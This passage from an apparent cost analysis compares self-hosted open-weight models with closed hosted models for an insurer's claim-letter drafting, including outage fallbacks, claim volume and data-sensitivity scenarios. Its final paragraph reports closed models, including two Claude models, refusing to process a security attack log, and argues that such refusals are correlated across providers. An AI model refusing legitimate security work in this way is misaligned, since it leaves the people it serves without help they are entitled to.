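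| Self-hosted open in production, closed in testing | $52,300 | 70% | Drafting continues, and releases wait unless there is a second judge | Half the time of two engineers |
| Closed in production, tested open fallback on a host | $7,200 | 85%, or 70% on the fallback | Minutes | A day or two a month |

For this insurer, the fourth design is the best of these. It costs $1,400 a month more than using closed models alone, but it lets the insurer keep working if the provider disappears. Both self-hosted designs cost about seven times as much, mostly for machines that would be idle more than 99% of the time. A model small enough to run on one graphics processor, with a second processor as a spare, would cut the bill to about $19,400, but most of that is for staff, and the drafts would probably be worse.

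Provos's division looks much better if the insurer uses a hosted open-weight endpoint in production instead of self-hosting. Each month, drafting and testing would cost about $150 at the $0.41 price, the closed judge $2,250 and a tested second host $1,000, for a total of $3,400. Handlers would also have to repair about 132 more letters a month because drafts on hard claims would be weaker, which would add roughly $1,800. The full cost of $5,200 is still $2,000 less than that of the fourth design.

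That advantage is only about a quarter of one handler's pay, and it depends on guesses about quality and on the open model being cheap. According to Vercel, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models in July. If the open model cost $3 per million tokens, the advantage would roughly halve. The insurer should test both models on its own hard claims before choosing, because a small difference in quality there matters more than any difference in listed prices.

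### When the answer changes

With 20 claims a day, production would use only 6.6 million tokens a month, and even the frontier model would cost just $66, so no saving on tokens could cover the cost of an engineer's time. An insurer this small should use a closed model, run its tests only before a change, and let handlers write the letters themselves during an outage. It should still keep its test cases in a form that works with any provider.

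At 40,000 claims a day, the frontier model would cost $132,000 a month for drafting alone. The $50,000 pair of servers could just about handle the load in working hours, so self-hosting would be much cheaper than the frontier model. But a hosted endpoint at $0.41 would cost only about $5,400, so the insurer would still need a reason besides money to run its own machines.

Harder work favours closed models. On the assumptions above, once about one claim in five is hard, repairing drafts costs as much as a hosted open model saves. A firm that handles mainly disputed injuries would easily pass that point. A firm with mixed claims could use a router to send burst pipes to an open model and injuries to a closed one. If the closed model became unavailable, the hard claims could go to senior handlers, who would probably want to read them anyway.

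If claims data can't leave the building, the insurer can't use either kind of API for real claims, so it must choose between self-hosting and having no assistant. Suppose each draft saves a handler ten minutes. Over 8,800 letters a month, that time is worth about $58,700, slightly more than the two large servers and their staff cost. The small model, at $19,400, would leave a wider margin if its drafts saved as much time. Digital Realty, a data-centre company, chose to self-host its internal chat system, which runs open-weight models on private infrastructure so that customer data never reaches an outside frontier model, according to 凤凰网. Kevin Cochrane of Vultr, which rents out such infrastructure, told Fierce Network that about 20% of companies' AI work would be this sensitive and the rest would go to frontier providers.

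A small team should be wary of self-hosting even when it would cost less. If only one engineer understands the servers, the assistant depends on that person as much as it would on a provider, and engineers often give less than 60 days' notice before leaving. If its rules allow, the team could instead pay a host to run the model under a contract that keeps the data in the team's country.

Security work calls for the fourth design in reverse order, with a self-hosted open model first and a closed one second. A refusal stops the work just as an outage does, and a second closed provider adds little protection against refusals because closed providers train their safeguards to block similar material. Both Claude models that Hugging Face tried refused to process its attack log, and Ng's team had trouble with Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools on the same review. If two closed models each refuse 10%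 of such tasks, the share that both refuse could be close to 10%, rather than the 1% expected if their refusals were independent.
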